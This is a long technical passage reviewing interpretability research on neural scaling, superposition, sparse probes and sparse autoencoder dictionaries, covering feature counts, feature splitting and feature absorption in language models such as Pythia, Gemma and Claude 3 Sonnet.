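The idea that larger models learn additional, rarer items predates this work. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which they called quanta. If a network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies of use follow a power law, then the loss also falls as a power law. They confirmed this on toy datasets. They then used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the scaling exponent observed in language models. Liu and colleagues note that such theories give the same results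 as weak superposition.

On this account, larger models have more skills, and narrow habits are among the last to be added as models grow. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that when $\alpha = 1$, the predicted exponent for model size is zero, so the loss would fall more slowly than any power of the size. Observed losses fall faster than that.

Frequency may also only partly determine the order in which a model learns skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several later explanations. In one, learning one skill sets off progress on the next. In another, broad training teaches the simpler skills that a narrow skill builds on. A model could then learn a rare skill built from common ones earlier than the rare skill's own frequency would suggest. The review also cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by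 groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model acquires new abilities one at a time.

### When leaving a feature out pays

Liu and colleagues obtained weak superposition by penalising long directions. Without such a penalty, rare features tend to overlap in the toy model because they seldom interfere with each other. Guo and colleagues show that when features are rare and independent, a network without overlap is never optimal.

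Narrow networks that overlap features can still drop some of them, which Guo and colleagues call partial representation. In their toy networks, loss fell slowly with width $m$ while some features were missing, and roughly as $1/m$ once all were present.

A feature is worth storing when the interference it adds is smaller than the error from dropping it. The error from dropping it does not depend on the width. The added interference falls as the layer widens, and rises with $k$, the average number of features active at once. For equally common features with the toy model's strengths, the approximations that Guo and colleagues use imply

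$$\frac{\text{interference added by storing a feature}}{\text{error from dropping it}} \approx \frac{k}{m}\ln\frac{d}{k} .$$

With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, the ratio is 1 at the rough critical width of 265, 0.26 at width 1,000 and 0.13 at width 2,000. The formula is an approximation for large systems and is least reliable near the critical width, but it shows how crowding changes with width. If the average number of active features, $k$, stays the same, doubling the width halves the share of it that one more rare feature takes up.

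If $k$, the number of active features, doubles along with the width, however, the harm from crowding hardly changes. A larger language model might well have more features active on each word, because it represents more about the text. The toy model can't show whether this happens, since the researcher sets $k$. Whether crowding puts less pressure on rare features in larger models depends at least as much on how fast the number of active features grows as on how fast the total number grows.

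Guo and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who distilled a language model into narrower networks by training them to imitate it. Below a critical width, the loss settled at a floor because the narrower network had discarded features. The critical width grew with $k \ln(d/k)$, as in the toy model. This is evidence that a network can be too narrow to hold all of a larger model's features, but it does not establish how much spare capacity the larger model has.

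### The test on open-weight models

Liu and colleagues compared their two regimes with four families of open-weight language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has a list of these models' features, so the researchers used tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A model's final weight matrix, called the output head, turns the last activation vector into a score for each token. The matrix has one row per token, and the researchers treated each row as the direction of a feature.

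Each vocabulary contains more than 50,000 tokens, far more than the model dimension $m$. No token's row had shrunk to zero, so the models represented every token, which indicates strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, although the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with exponent $\alpha$ close to 1.

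They then measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0 .$$

The constant $L_0$ covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the uncertainty of language itself, and has a separate value for each combination of model family and dataset. All models share the same $C$ and exponent $\alpha_m$. The fit gave $\alpha_m = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

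Under weak superposition, the loss would fall much more slowly. With $\alpha = 1$ and 50,000 tokens, the share of occurrences left out is $\ln(d/m)/\ln d$, and doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would cut that share only to 0.82 of its original value. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width cuts the size-dependent part of the loss to 0.53 of its original value, close to the 0.5 expected under strong superposition. The toy model uses squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability given to the correct next token. Liu and colleagues argue that small overlaps affect both losses in the same way.

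The evidence supports cleaner features in larger models, but it can't show whether those models also have more features, because it covers only tokens. A tokenizer built separately from the language model fixes the vocabulary, so a larger model can't add token features. The toy model also holds the number of features constant. A feature for "this is a tax return from a small business" has no row in the output head, so it isn't measured. Such features might have become more numerous in the larger models while the token directions became cleaner.

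Tokens may also be more likely than other features to keep their directions. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy favours a nonzero row even for an unimportant token, because the row can then point away from other tokens and avoid interfering with them. If so, the fact that every token has a direction is weak evidence that a middle layer represents every useful property of the text.

An exponent near 1 does not identify the mechanism either. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier theory in which many parts of the network do the same job with independent errors, so averaging over more of them lowers the loss as $1/m$. They think this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than their task needs. The two explanations have very different implications for spare capacity, because in the averaging theory a larger model uses its extra room for duplicates, which something else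 could in principle replace.

Depth also makes the fit harder to interpret. Wider models in these families have more layers, so the fitted exponent combines the effects of better representation and more processing. Liu and colleagues reason that these two contributions to the loss could fall at similar rates if designers balance width and depth well. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the output head but do not identify why the loss falls throughout the network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter model width or feature statistics.

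In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$, where $m$ is the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the parameters by 5.7. If interference falls as $1/m$, the same doubling halves it. Capacity for computation therefore grows faster than interference falls, and a large collection of habits would mostly use that capacity. Liu and colleagues add that growth from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seems to come mainly from depth, so their result may describe the largest models less well.

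Crowding may be useful, and larger models may not outgrow it. Among toy networks of equal width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. The average squared overlap between features can also fall while the number of features per dimension rises. For example, a layer of width 1,000 with one million features has 1,000 features per dimension, and a layer of width 2,000 with four million has 2,000. In the best arrangement, the average squared overlap drops from about 0.001 in the first layer to 0.0005 in the second.

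### Named features in models of different sizes

Researchers can study how features other than tokens change with scale by looking for the same property of text in models of several sizes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each property, the researchers trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that may use at most $k$ neurons from a layer. Here $k$ counts neurons, and it ranged from 256 down to 1. If a probe does well with a single neuron, that neuron closely tracks the property, and the more neurons a probe needs, the more spread out the representation is.

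On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some of the simplest properties of plain text were more concentrated in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

Gurnee and colleagues explain this with two opposing processes. The first follows the order of learning that Michaud and colleagues proposed, in which small models already have the common features and rarer ones get a dedicated neuron only in larger models. The second is splitting. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in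 the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific. Gurnee and colleagues offered this example as a possible explanation and did not measure such a split.

When a larger model has a dedicated neuron for a feature and a smaller model doesn't, the larger model may have gained a new feature, or the smaller model may already represent that feature across many shared neurons. Comparing probes of different sizes helps distinguish these cases, because a probe that reads 256 neurons should still find a feature that the smaller model spreads across a layer. Failing to find the feature would be weaker evidence than finding it, since it could be spread across more than 256 neurons or across several layers.

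It is also hard to use probes to distinguish superposition from finer features. Suppose a probe for athletes works only when it uses several neurons. The layer might represent athletes with neurons that also represent unrelated features, or it might have one neuron for each sport. In the second case, only one of the neurons should fire for a given athlete, so checking which neurons fire together can help distinguish the two. That check fails for a property that combines several others. To detect a living female soccer player, a probe might need separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer, all of which fire at once.

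Gurnee and colleagues also switched off individual neurons that responded to French text. Losing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average in the model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2 per cent in the model with 6.9 billion. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which had about 44 times as many neurons. The larger model might have finer features for different kinds of French, or it might have several neurons that perform nearly the same function. Either would use extra capacity, but only the finer features would be narrower. One neuron in each of two models is too little evidence to establish a trend.

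Crowding also varied within each model. In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Three of these neurons responded to "social security", and their combined activity separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other word pairs tested. Weight patterns associated with superposition were strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to track broad contexts such as French or Python code. Comparing model sizes at one layer could therefore miss changes elsewhere, and a single crowding figure for a whole model would average over very different layers.

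### Larger models and harder reconstructions

Sparse probes find only the properties a researcher thinks to look for. SAEs avoid this limit, but they make it harder to compare model sizes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced a way to train very large SAEs with a fixed number of active latents on each input, and used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Reconstruction error followed regular scaling laws in both the total number of latents and the number active at once. Larger SAEs also generally scored better on the paper's measures of latent quality.

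Such curves show how well dictionaries of different sizes fit the same activations. A natural way to compare language models is to count the latents each needs to reach a given reconstruction error. A larger model might need more because it has more features, but there are other possible reasons. Its activation vectors are longer, and more of their variation may lie outside any small set of directions. It may also have more features active at once.

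Suppose two models have the same 1,000 features, but a typical input activates ten in the first model and 20 in the second. An SAE that allows ten active latents can give each feature in the first model its own latent. For the second model, an SAE with the same limit has to cover 20 features with ten latents, which it can do only if some latents stand for combinations of features. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so the SAE might need a far larger dictionary even though the second model has no additional features. A higher latent count would therefore be evidence that reconstruction is harder. It would be evidence of more features only if something else ruled out this explanation.

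### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to turn SAE activity into a measure of crowding. Let $q_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activity of all latents over many inputs. Their number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right),$$

and they measure superposition as $F$ divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one latent has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, $F$ is about 1.2.

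The measure $F$ gives little weight to latents that are rarely active. That makes sense for estimating how much of a layer's capacity is in regular use, but it is a serious drawback for research on narrow behaviors, because $F$ would hardly change even if a model gained thousands of behaviors that are rarely triggered.

In toy networks, where Bereska and colleagues knew the right answer, $F$ tracked it closely, with a correlation of 0.94. The only pretrained language model they measured was the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. In one early layer, 21,000 latents were active at some point. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. They warn that counts depend on the SAE's settings and are meaningful mainly as comparisons under the same settings. Because they measured only one language model,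 their result can't show whether features become more numerous or cleaner as language models grow.

Bereska and colleagues varied the width of small image classifiers. They trained these networks on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, and compared the number of effective features with that of the same network after ordinary training. Networks with eight hidden neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even when they had to tell ten classes apart. Larger versions of a deeper classifier also gained more features than smaller ones. Harder tasks shifted the results towards fewer features. Bereska and colleagues describe these gains and losses as regimes of abundance and scarcity, which depend on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity.

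This is direct evidence that small networks with more room can add features to meet a new demand. But it concerns a change in training at each width, so it does not establish that wider networks had more features to begin with. The result for the deeper classifier also comes from only a few widths.

Extra width can also stay unused. Bereska and colleagues studied transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. A version of the reversal program with 45 dimensions had only about 12 effective features, and networks trained from scratch reached the same number. When the researchers compressed the networks below that width, performance declined and then collapsed, and no superposition appeared. They suspect that these tasks use most features on every input, so overlapping features would interfere too much. A narrow task can therefore leave dimensions unused that a varied task with sparse features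 can fill.

Models can also use extra room for redundancy. In small networks, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half and affected the narrowest networks most. Bereska and colleagues propose that each feature spread over several neurons to survive the random losses, which left less room for other features. If larger language models also keep duplicates, that would help explain why removing one neuron that responds to French has little effect, and it would mean that some of their extra neurons don't hold new features.

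In one experiment, Bereska and colleagues measured crowding in a small network whose width stayed fixed while it learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Networks trained on tasks like this often memorise the training examples first and only much later generalise to new ones, a change known as grokking. The number of effective features fell sharply when the network began to generalise. Bereska and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a stored table of answers to a compact rule. The network had already stored the table at the same width, so a lack of room can't by itself explain the switch.

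## What larger dictionaries find in a fixed model

Researchers can also fit dictionaries with increasing numbers of latents to the same layer of one model, so that only the description of the layer changes.

### One latent becomes three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first reported feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to those neurons' activations. With 512 latents, one latent fired on all text in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three shared that text, and with 16,384, many more did.

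One of the three features fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the base64 strings. Its strongest examples decoded to readable text, while those for the other two did not.

The distinction between letters and digits matters for predicting the next token. The tokenizer usually joins adjacent digits into a single token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by more digits. Accordingly, the digit latent's direction gave much less weight to digits as the next token.

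Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. A small dictionary had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and its direction raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". These differences show that the neurons' activity varies with the subject in ways that affect the output, but not whether the model has a separate feature for each subject or one that varies gradually.

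Bricken and colleagues also argued that the narrow features were already in the model. Small dictionaries contained many latents that each fired on every instance of one token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. A model doesn't need neurons in this layer for that, because it can learn which tokens tend to follow P without them. They proposed that the model had learned many features for P in different contexts, and that the small dictionaries had merged them. Larger dictionaries did contain various context-specific P latents.

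That argument assumes that the model doesn't use neurons for work it could do elsewhere, but the same study has a counterexample. One latent predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". The model could in principle make this prediction with attention alone (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), but the neurons also contribute.

### How to recognise a split

Comparing decoder directions is one way to decide whether a San Francisco latent in a small dictionary is related to an Alcatraz latent in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related meanings formed clusters, with small angles between their decoder directions.

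The other method compares when the latents fire, but ordinary similarity between activations can miss a split. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow latent fires with strength 1 on ten of those tokens and nowhere else. The cosine similarity between their activations is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32 ,$$

which is low even though the broad latent fires wherever the narrow one does. Bricken and colleagues therefore used a masked version. They computed the similarity on only the tokens where one latent fires, repeated this for the other latent, and took the larger result. On the ten tokens where the narrow latent fires, the similarity is 1. They drew a link between two latents when the masked similarity was above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the resulting graph readable.

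Some latents split into several and others merged, so a latent in the larger dictionary could have more than one parent, and the links did not form a tree. Both methods compare latents only with other latents. A small angle and overlapping activity show that two latents describe related parts of the same activations, but not whether the model's later layers treat the narrower case separately.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

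Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. In their dictionary of about one million latents, one latent represented San Francisco. The dictionary of four million had two latents in its place, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. Nearby directions in the largest dictionary represented places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, and somewhat more distant ones represented Lake Tahoe and Yosemite.

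The Golden Gate Bridge has its own latent in the largest dictionary. In the smallest, a latent for popular tourist attractions fires on the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Someone with only the smallest dictionary could still tell that a text was about a famous landmark.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries had no such predecessor. The four-million and 34-million dictionaries both had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco directions. The one-million dictionary had none there, and its nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

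The dictionaries differ less in their number of live latents than in their total size. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, so the largest had only about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Some of these latents may just fire very rarely, since one that fires on one token in a billion has a 99 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

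Outsiders don't know the model's width, so they can only estimate the number of latents per dimension. One reader guessed that the model has about 12,000 dimensions, like OpenAI's older GPT-3, which gives roughly 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension for the three dictionaries. The same reader thought the width could be as high as 30,000, which would reduce the last figure to about 1,133. These ratios compare the size of each dictionary with the model's width and don't show how crowded the layer is.

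### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. They gave the model a prompt that ended with the concept, took the five latents that were most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater judged whether any of the explanations was specific to that concept.

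Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was similar for all four kinds of concept. For each dictionary, it was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}} .$$

If the text mentions a city once in every 8 million tokens, the last column of the table shows that frequency divided by this rough threshold. A value above 1 means the dictionary probably has a latent for the city.

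| Dictionary size | Live latents | Rough threshold | City's frequency relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 0.13 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 0.34 |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 1.5 |

The city would probably be missing from the first two dictionaries and present in the third, although what the model has learned about it is the same in all three cases. Templeton and colleagues would expect to need on the order of a billion live latents to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, about 85 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

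They speculated that the relation comes from Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents covers roughly the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. The toy networks also stored common features and dropped rare ones, but here the shortage is in the dictionary. A latent reduces an SAE's training loss more if it helps on many tokens, so training favors covering common concepts first, even if the model represents rare ones just as clearly.

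The rare concepts may also appear too seldom in the SAE's training data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a latent for it, the data required grows in proportion to the number of latents. These SAEs were trained on data very similar to the text that Sonnet trained on, so the results can't distinguish concepts that are rare in the model's training data from those that are rare in the SAE's. The SAEs' data also included none of the human-assistant dialogues that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude, so a behavior the model learned from those dialogues could be well established and still lack a latent.

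A feature's absence from the dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found, and thought their count was quite likely orders of magnitude too low. Finding every feature in every layer by the same method would have taken much more computing power than training the model.

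However, the missing boroughs might not have features of their own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, several broader latents can identify a concept together. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state are enough to specify New York City. The model could similarly represent some boroughs as combinations of features such as "London", "south of the river" and "suburban". It would then represent all of the boroughs without having a feature for each, and even an ideal dictionary would lack some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues were looking for.

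### Finer latents and new content

A larger dictionary can divide something that the smaller one already covered, as with San Francisco, or cover something that the smaller one missed, as with earthquakes. More detail about San Francisco might reflect only how finely the researcher chose to divide the topic, whereas the earthquake latent describes activity that no latent had described before.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to sort latents into these groups. They worked with text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole document for search. The embeddings came from about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, and the three main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder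 direction.

Some latents recurred almost unchanged in the larger dictionaries instead of splitting. Each of the three astrophysics dictionaries had one latent for O-type stars, a class of very hot stars, and the cosine similarities between the three directions were all above 0.98. The dictionaries also shared a latent for periodic signals, but the larger ones added narrower latents around it. The largest had one for repeating brightness changes in blazars, a type of active galaxy.

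The nearest match can also be misleading. All three dictionaries had a latent for luminous blue variables, a rare type of star. This latent was also the nearest match for two others in the largest dictionary, one for Lyman break galaxies and one for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe an expanding universe. Neither topic has much to do with the star, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the match may come from the similar abbreviations LBV, LBG and LTB. They regard both latents as new content because the smaller dictionaries had no broader latent that covered either topic. A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, so researchers still have to check whether the two latents share a meaning and fire on the same documents.

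O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether latents split cleanly into narrower ones as dictionaries grew. They matched latents in the smallest dictionary to those in the largest, first directly and then through the middle one. If every latent split cleanly, both methods would give the same set. Excluding latents that recurred in all three dictionaries, the two sets usually overlapped by less than 60 per cent.

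Part of the mismatch may come from the number of latents allowed to be active per abstract, which was 16 in the smallest dictionary, 32 in the middle one and 64 in the largest. When O'Neill and colleagues changed only this number, the directions in the dictionaries grew less alike, just as they did when only the total number of latents changed. The same embeddings can therefore yield different latents without a larger dictionary.

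General latents can remain alongside the narrow ones. Within a single dictionary, O'Neill and colleagues found "feature families", in which a broad parent latent fires together with several narrower children. In the smallest astrophysics dictionary, the children of a typical family fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another, but the ratio was only 2.4 in the smallest computer science dictionary. The number of narrow latents in such families is not evidence against a shared general representation, because the dictionary contains both.

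These results are useful as a guide to method, but they are weak evidence about large language models. An embedding summarises a finished document, whereas a layer of a language model holds the information used to choose the next token. The abstracts also came from two narrow fields, and O'Neill and colleagues describe their dictionaries as quite small for general text.

### What remains unexplained

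Reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, as it should if larger dictionaries keep adding content that smaller ones missed, but it may level off above zero. Each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the part that dictionaries leave unexplained.

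They used the dictionaries from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an openly available set for Google's Gemma 2 models. For layer 20 of the model with 9 billion parameters, they compared dictionaries of different sizes $F$ with about 60 active latents per token. They fitted the unexplained share of the variance with a power law plus a constant,

$$U(F) = c + aF^{-b} .$$

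As $F$ grows, the second term approaches zero and $U$ approaches $c$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already fitted a curve of this form, and suggested as an explanation that part of the activation vector might be dense, like random noise, so that a few active latents could not describe it.

The floor $c$ has to be extrapolated, because no one can train an infinitely large dictionary. Over a limited range, curves with very different floors can look alike. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two curves are measured at three dictionary sizes, each eight times the last. A curve with a floor of 0.20 could give $U$ values of 0.32, 0.26 and 0.23, while a curve with no floor could give 0.32, 0.27 and 0.23. With a dictionary 4,096 times larger than the third, the first curve would be at 0.20 and the second at 0.12. Measuring more sizes would narrow the range of possible floors,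 but any estimate would still assume that the trend continues.

Engels and colleagues gave a reason to think the error floor is real. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the original activation vector. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they examined, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same across very different sizes. From this they concluded that features still missing from the dictionary contribute mainly to the linear error.

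Further tests supported the division. An SAE trained on only the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well than one trained on only the linear error, and its latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error still matters to the model. When the researchers put imperfect reconstructions back into the network, each part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If the nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow, SAEs of this kind will miss some of the model's useful activity however many latents they have.

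The size of the floor says little about how many rare features are missing. Suppose a dictionary lacks 10,000 features, each of which is active on one token in 12 million and then accounts for 1 per cent of the variance. Averaged over all tokens, the missing features together account for

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000008$$

of the variance, or less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. A dictionary could add every one of them without any visible change in the error curve. The triggers of rarely used habits would be just as hard to see, so a flat curve is not evidence that a dictionary has found them all.

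### Reading the latents as features

If Bricken and colleagues are right, the results are evidence of many narrow features. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return given a large enough dictionary. In their account, many of these features form groups that are active in similar contexts and have similar effects on the output, so the model stores them in directions that are very close together. A dictionary with too few latents covers each group with one broad latent, even though the model keeps the features separate.

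If that is correct, the eleven San Francisco latents match the model's own features more closely than the single latent did. The model would already have the narrow features, and each larger dictionary would find more of them, roughly from most to least frequent. The number of live latents would then be an approximate lower bound on the number of features, so Claude 3 Sonnet would have at least several million in one layer. A layer with that many narrow content features would probably also have room to represent the contexts of many narrow habits.

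Even if the conjecture were true, latents would not be habits. A latent for Alcatraz shows that the model can recognise the topic, but a habit also needs weights that produce a response, and a count of latents does not include those. Templeton and colleagues give the same caution about their latents for deception, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

Finer latents could also be an artifact of the SAE, which may lower its loss by splitting a single feature of the model into convenient pieces when it has more latents available. Bricken and colleagues left open whether features are what a model is made of or just a convenient description after the fact. Determining whether the pieces belong to the model requires other tests, such as checking for absorption, swapping latents between dictionaries, and retraining to see whether the same latents return.

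## Whether feature splitting belongs to the model or the dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet's weights were the same whether the dictionary had one latent for San Francisco or eleven. Since only the dictionary changed, the split can't show any effect of model size. To show that larger models have narrower features, researchers would have to compare models, and they would face all the difficulties that come with probes and reconstruction errors.

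Splitting might still show that this one model has narrow features, unless the SAE divides or combines features only to lower its own loss.

### A split that adds no information

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an example of this kind of split with two features, A and B. A could be "the text is in French" and B "the text mentions a dog". Each is either present or absent, with directions $v_A$ and $v_B$, so the activation vector is always $0$, $v_A$, $v_B$ or $v_A + v_B$.

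Two latents, one per feature, can rebuild all four vectors exactly. So can three latents that stand for "French without a dog", "a dog but not French" and "French with a dog", if the last one has the direction $v_A + v_B$. The average number of active latents is

$$\text{two latents: } p_A + p_B, \qquad \text{three latents: } p_A + p_B - p_{AB},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both features are present. The three-latent dictionary is sparser whenever the features sometimes occur together. The length-weighted penalty $S$ in the SAE's loss ranks the two dictionaries the same way. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ have length 1 and are at right angles, a French text about a dog costs 2 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, with the combined one.

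The model in this example only adds two directions together. Computing "a French text about a dog" as a separate feature would take more weights, so the third latent is no sign that the model has used capacity on the combination. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a larger example with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one per combination, need only one active.

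Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing a dictionary by its description length, the number of bits needed to record what the latents do, instead of by sparsity alone. Suppose French and dogs each occur in 10 per cent of texts. If they are independent, both occur in 1 per cent of texts. Recording each latent separately then takes 0.938 bits per text with two latents, and 0.954 with three (French only, dogs only, and both). The split lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but makes the description slightly longer. If both occur in 8 per cent of texts, the three latents take 0.685 bits, while the two still take 0.938. Giving a common combination its own latent can therefore shorten the description, though the model may still not treat the combination as a unit.

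Their experiment with images of handwritten digits shows how much the choice of dictionary matters. They compared dictionaries that had the same reconstruction error but different sizes and sparsity. Latents looked like whole digits from the dataset in the largest and sparsest dictionaries, and like small fragments in the densest ones. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share.

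Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that an SAE's loss can be lower with hundreds of latents than with two, even when the data contain only two features. Their data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty weights.

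### Gaps in a general latent

The same saving can leave a general latent in place but stop it from firing on some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues also review, called this feature absorption. Suppose one feature is "the word begins with S" and another is "the word is *short*", with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1 at right angles. The activation vector is $w_1$ for other words in S and $w_1 + w_2$ for "short". Now consider a family of dictionaries with two latents,

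$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot \mathbf{x}\big), \quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}), \quad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1 w_1 + f_2\,(w_2 + \delta w_1),$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. On "short", the first latent has strength $1-\delta$ and the second has strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1 = w_1 + w_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activity is $2-\delta$, so a penalty on activity pushes $\delta$ up. At $\delta = 1$, the general latent is silent on "short" and the specific latent's direction includes "begins with S". Weighting by length gives a cost of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2, exactly the saving in the example of French and dogs. This derivation covers one family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall absorbs.

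Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a trained model, Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. When they switched off the "short" latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters. Switching off any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the "begins with S" component from the "short" latent's direction.

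The model therefore did represent and use the first letter of "short". Someone looking only at the dictionary might conclude that the model had a rule for words starting with S and a separate habit for "short". Absorption can make a general rule look like a collection of exceptions, which matters when splitting is offered as evidence that a model has learned narrow habits.

Mean absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. How common absorption is remains uncertain, because these rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand and the tests on trained models covered only first-letter spelling.

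### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if its loss, including the usual penalty on activity, is at a minimum. One consequence is that an optimal dictionary can't contain two latents with different directions if one fires only when the other does.

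If a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for labradors, the labrador latent never fires without the dog latent, and some small change to the pair will lower the loss. Splitting removes this overlap by giving each breed its own latent and dropping the general one, while absorption narrows the dog latent to "dogs other than labradors". Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the resulting latents covers whatever the others don't.

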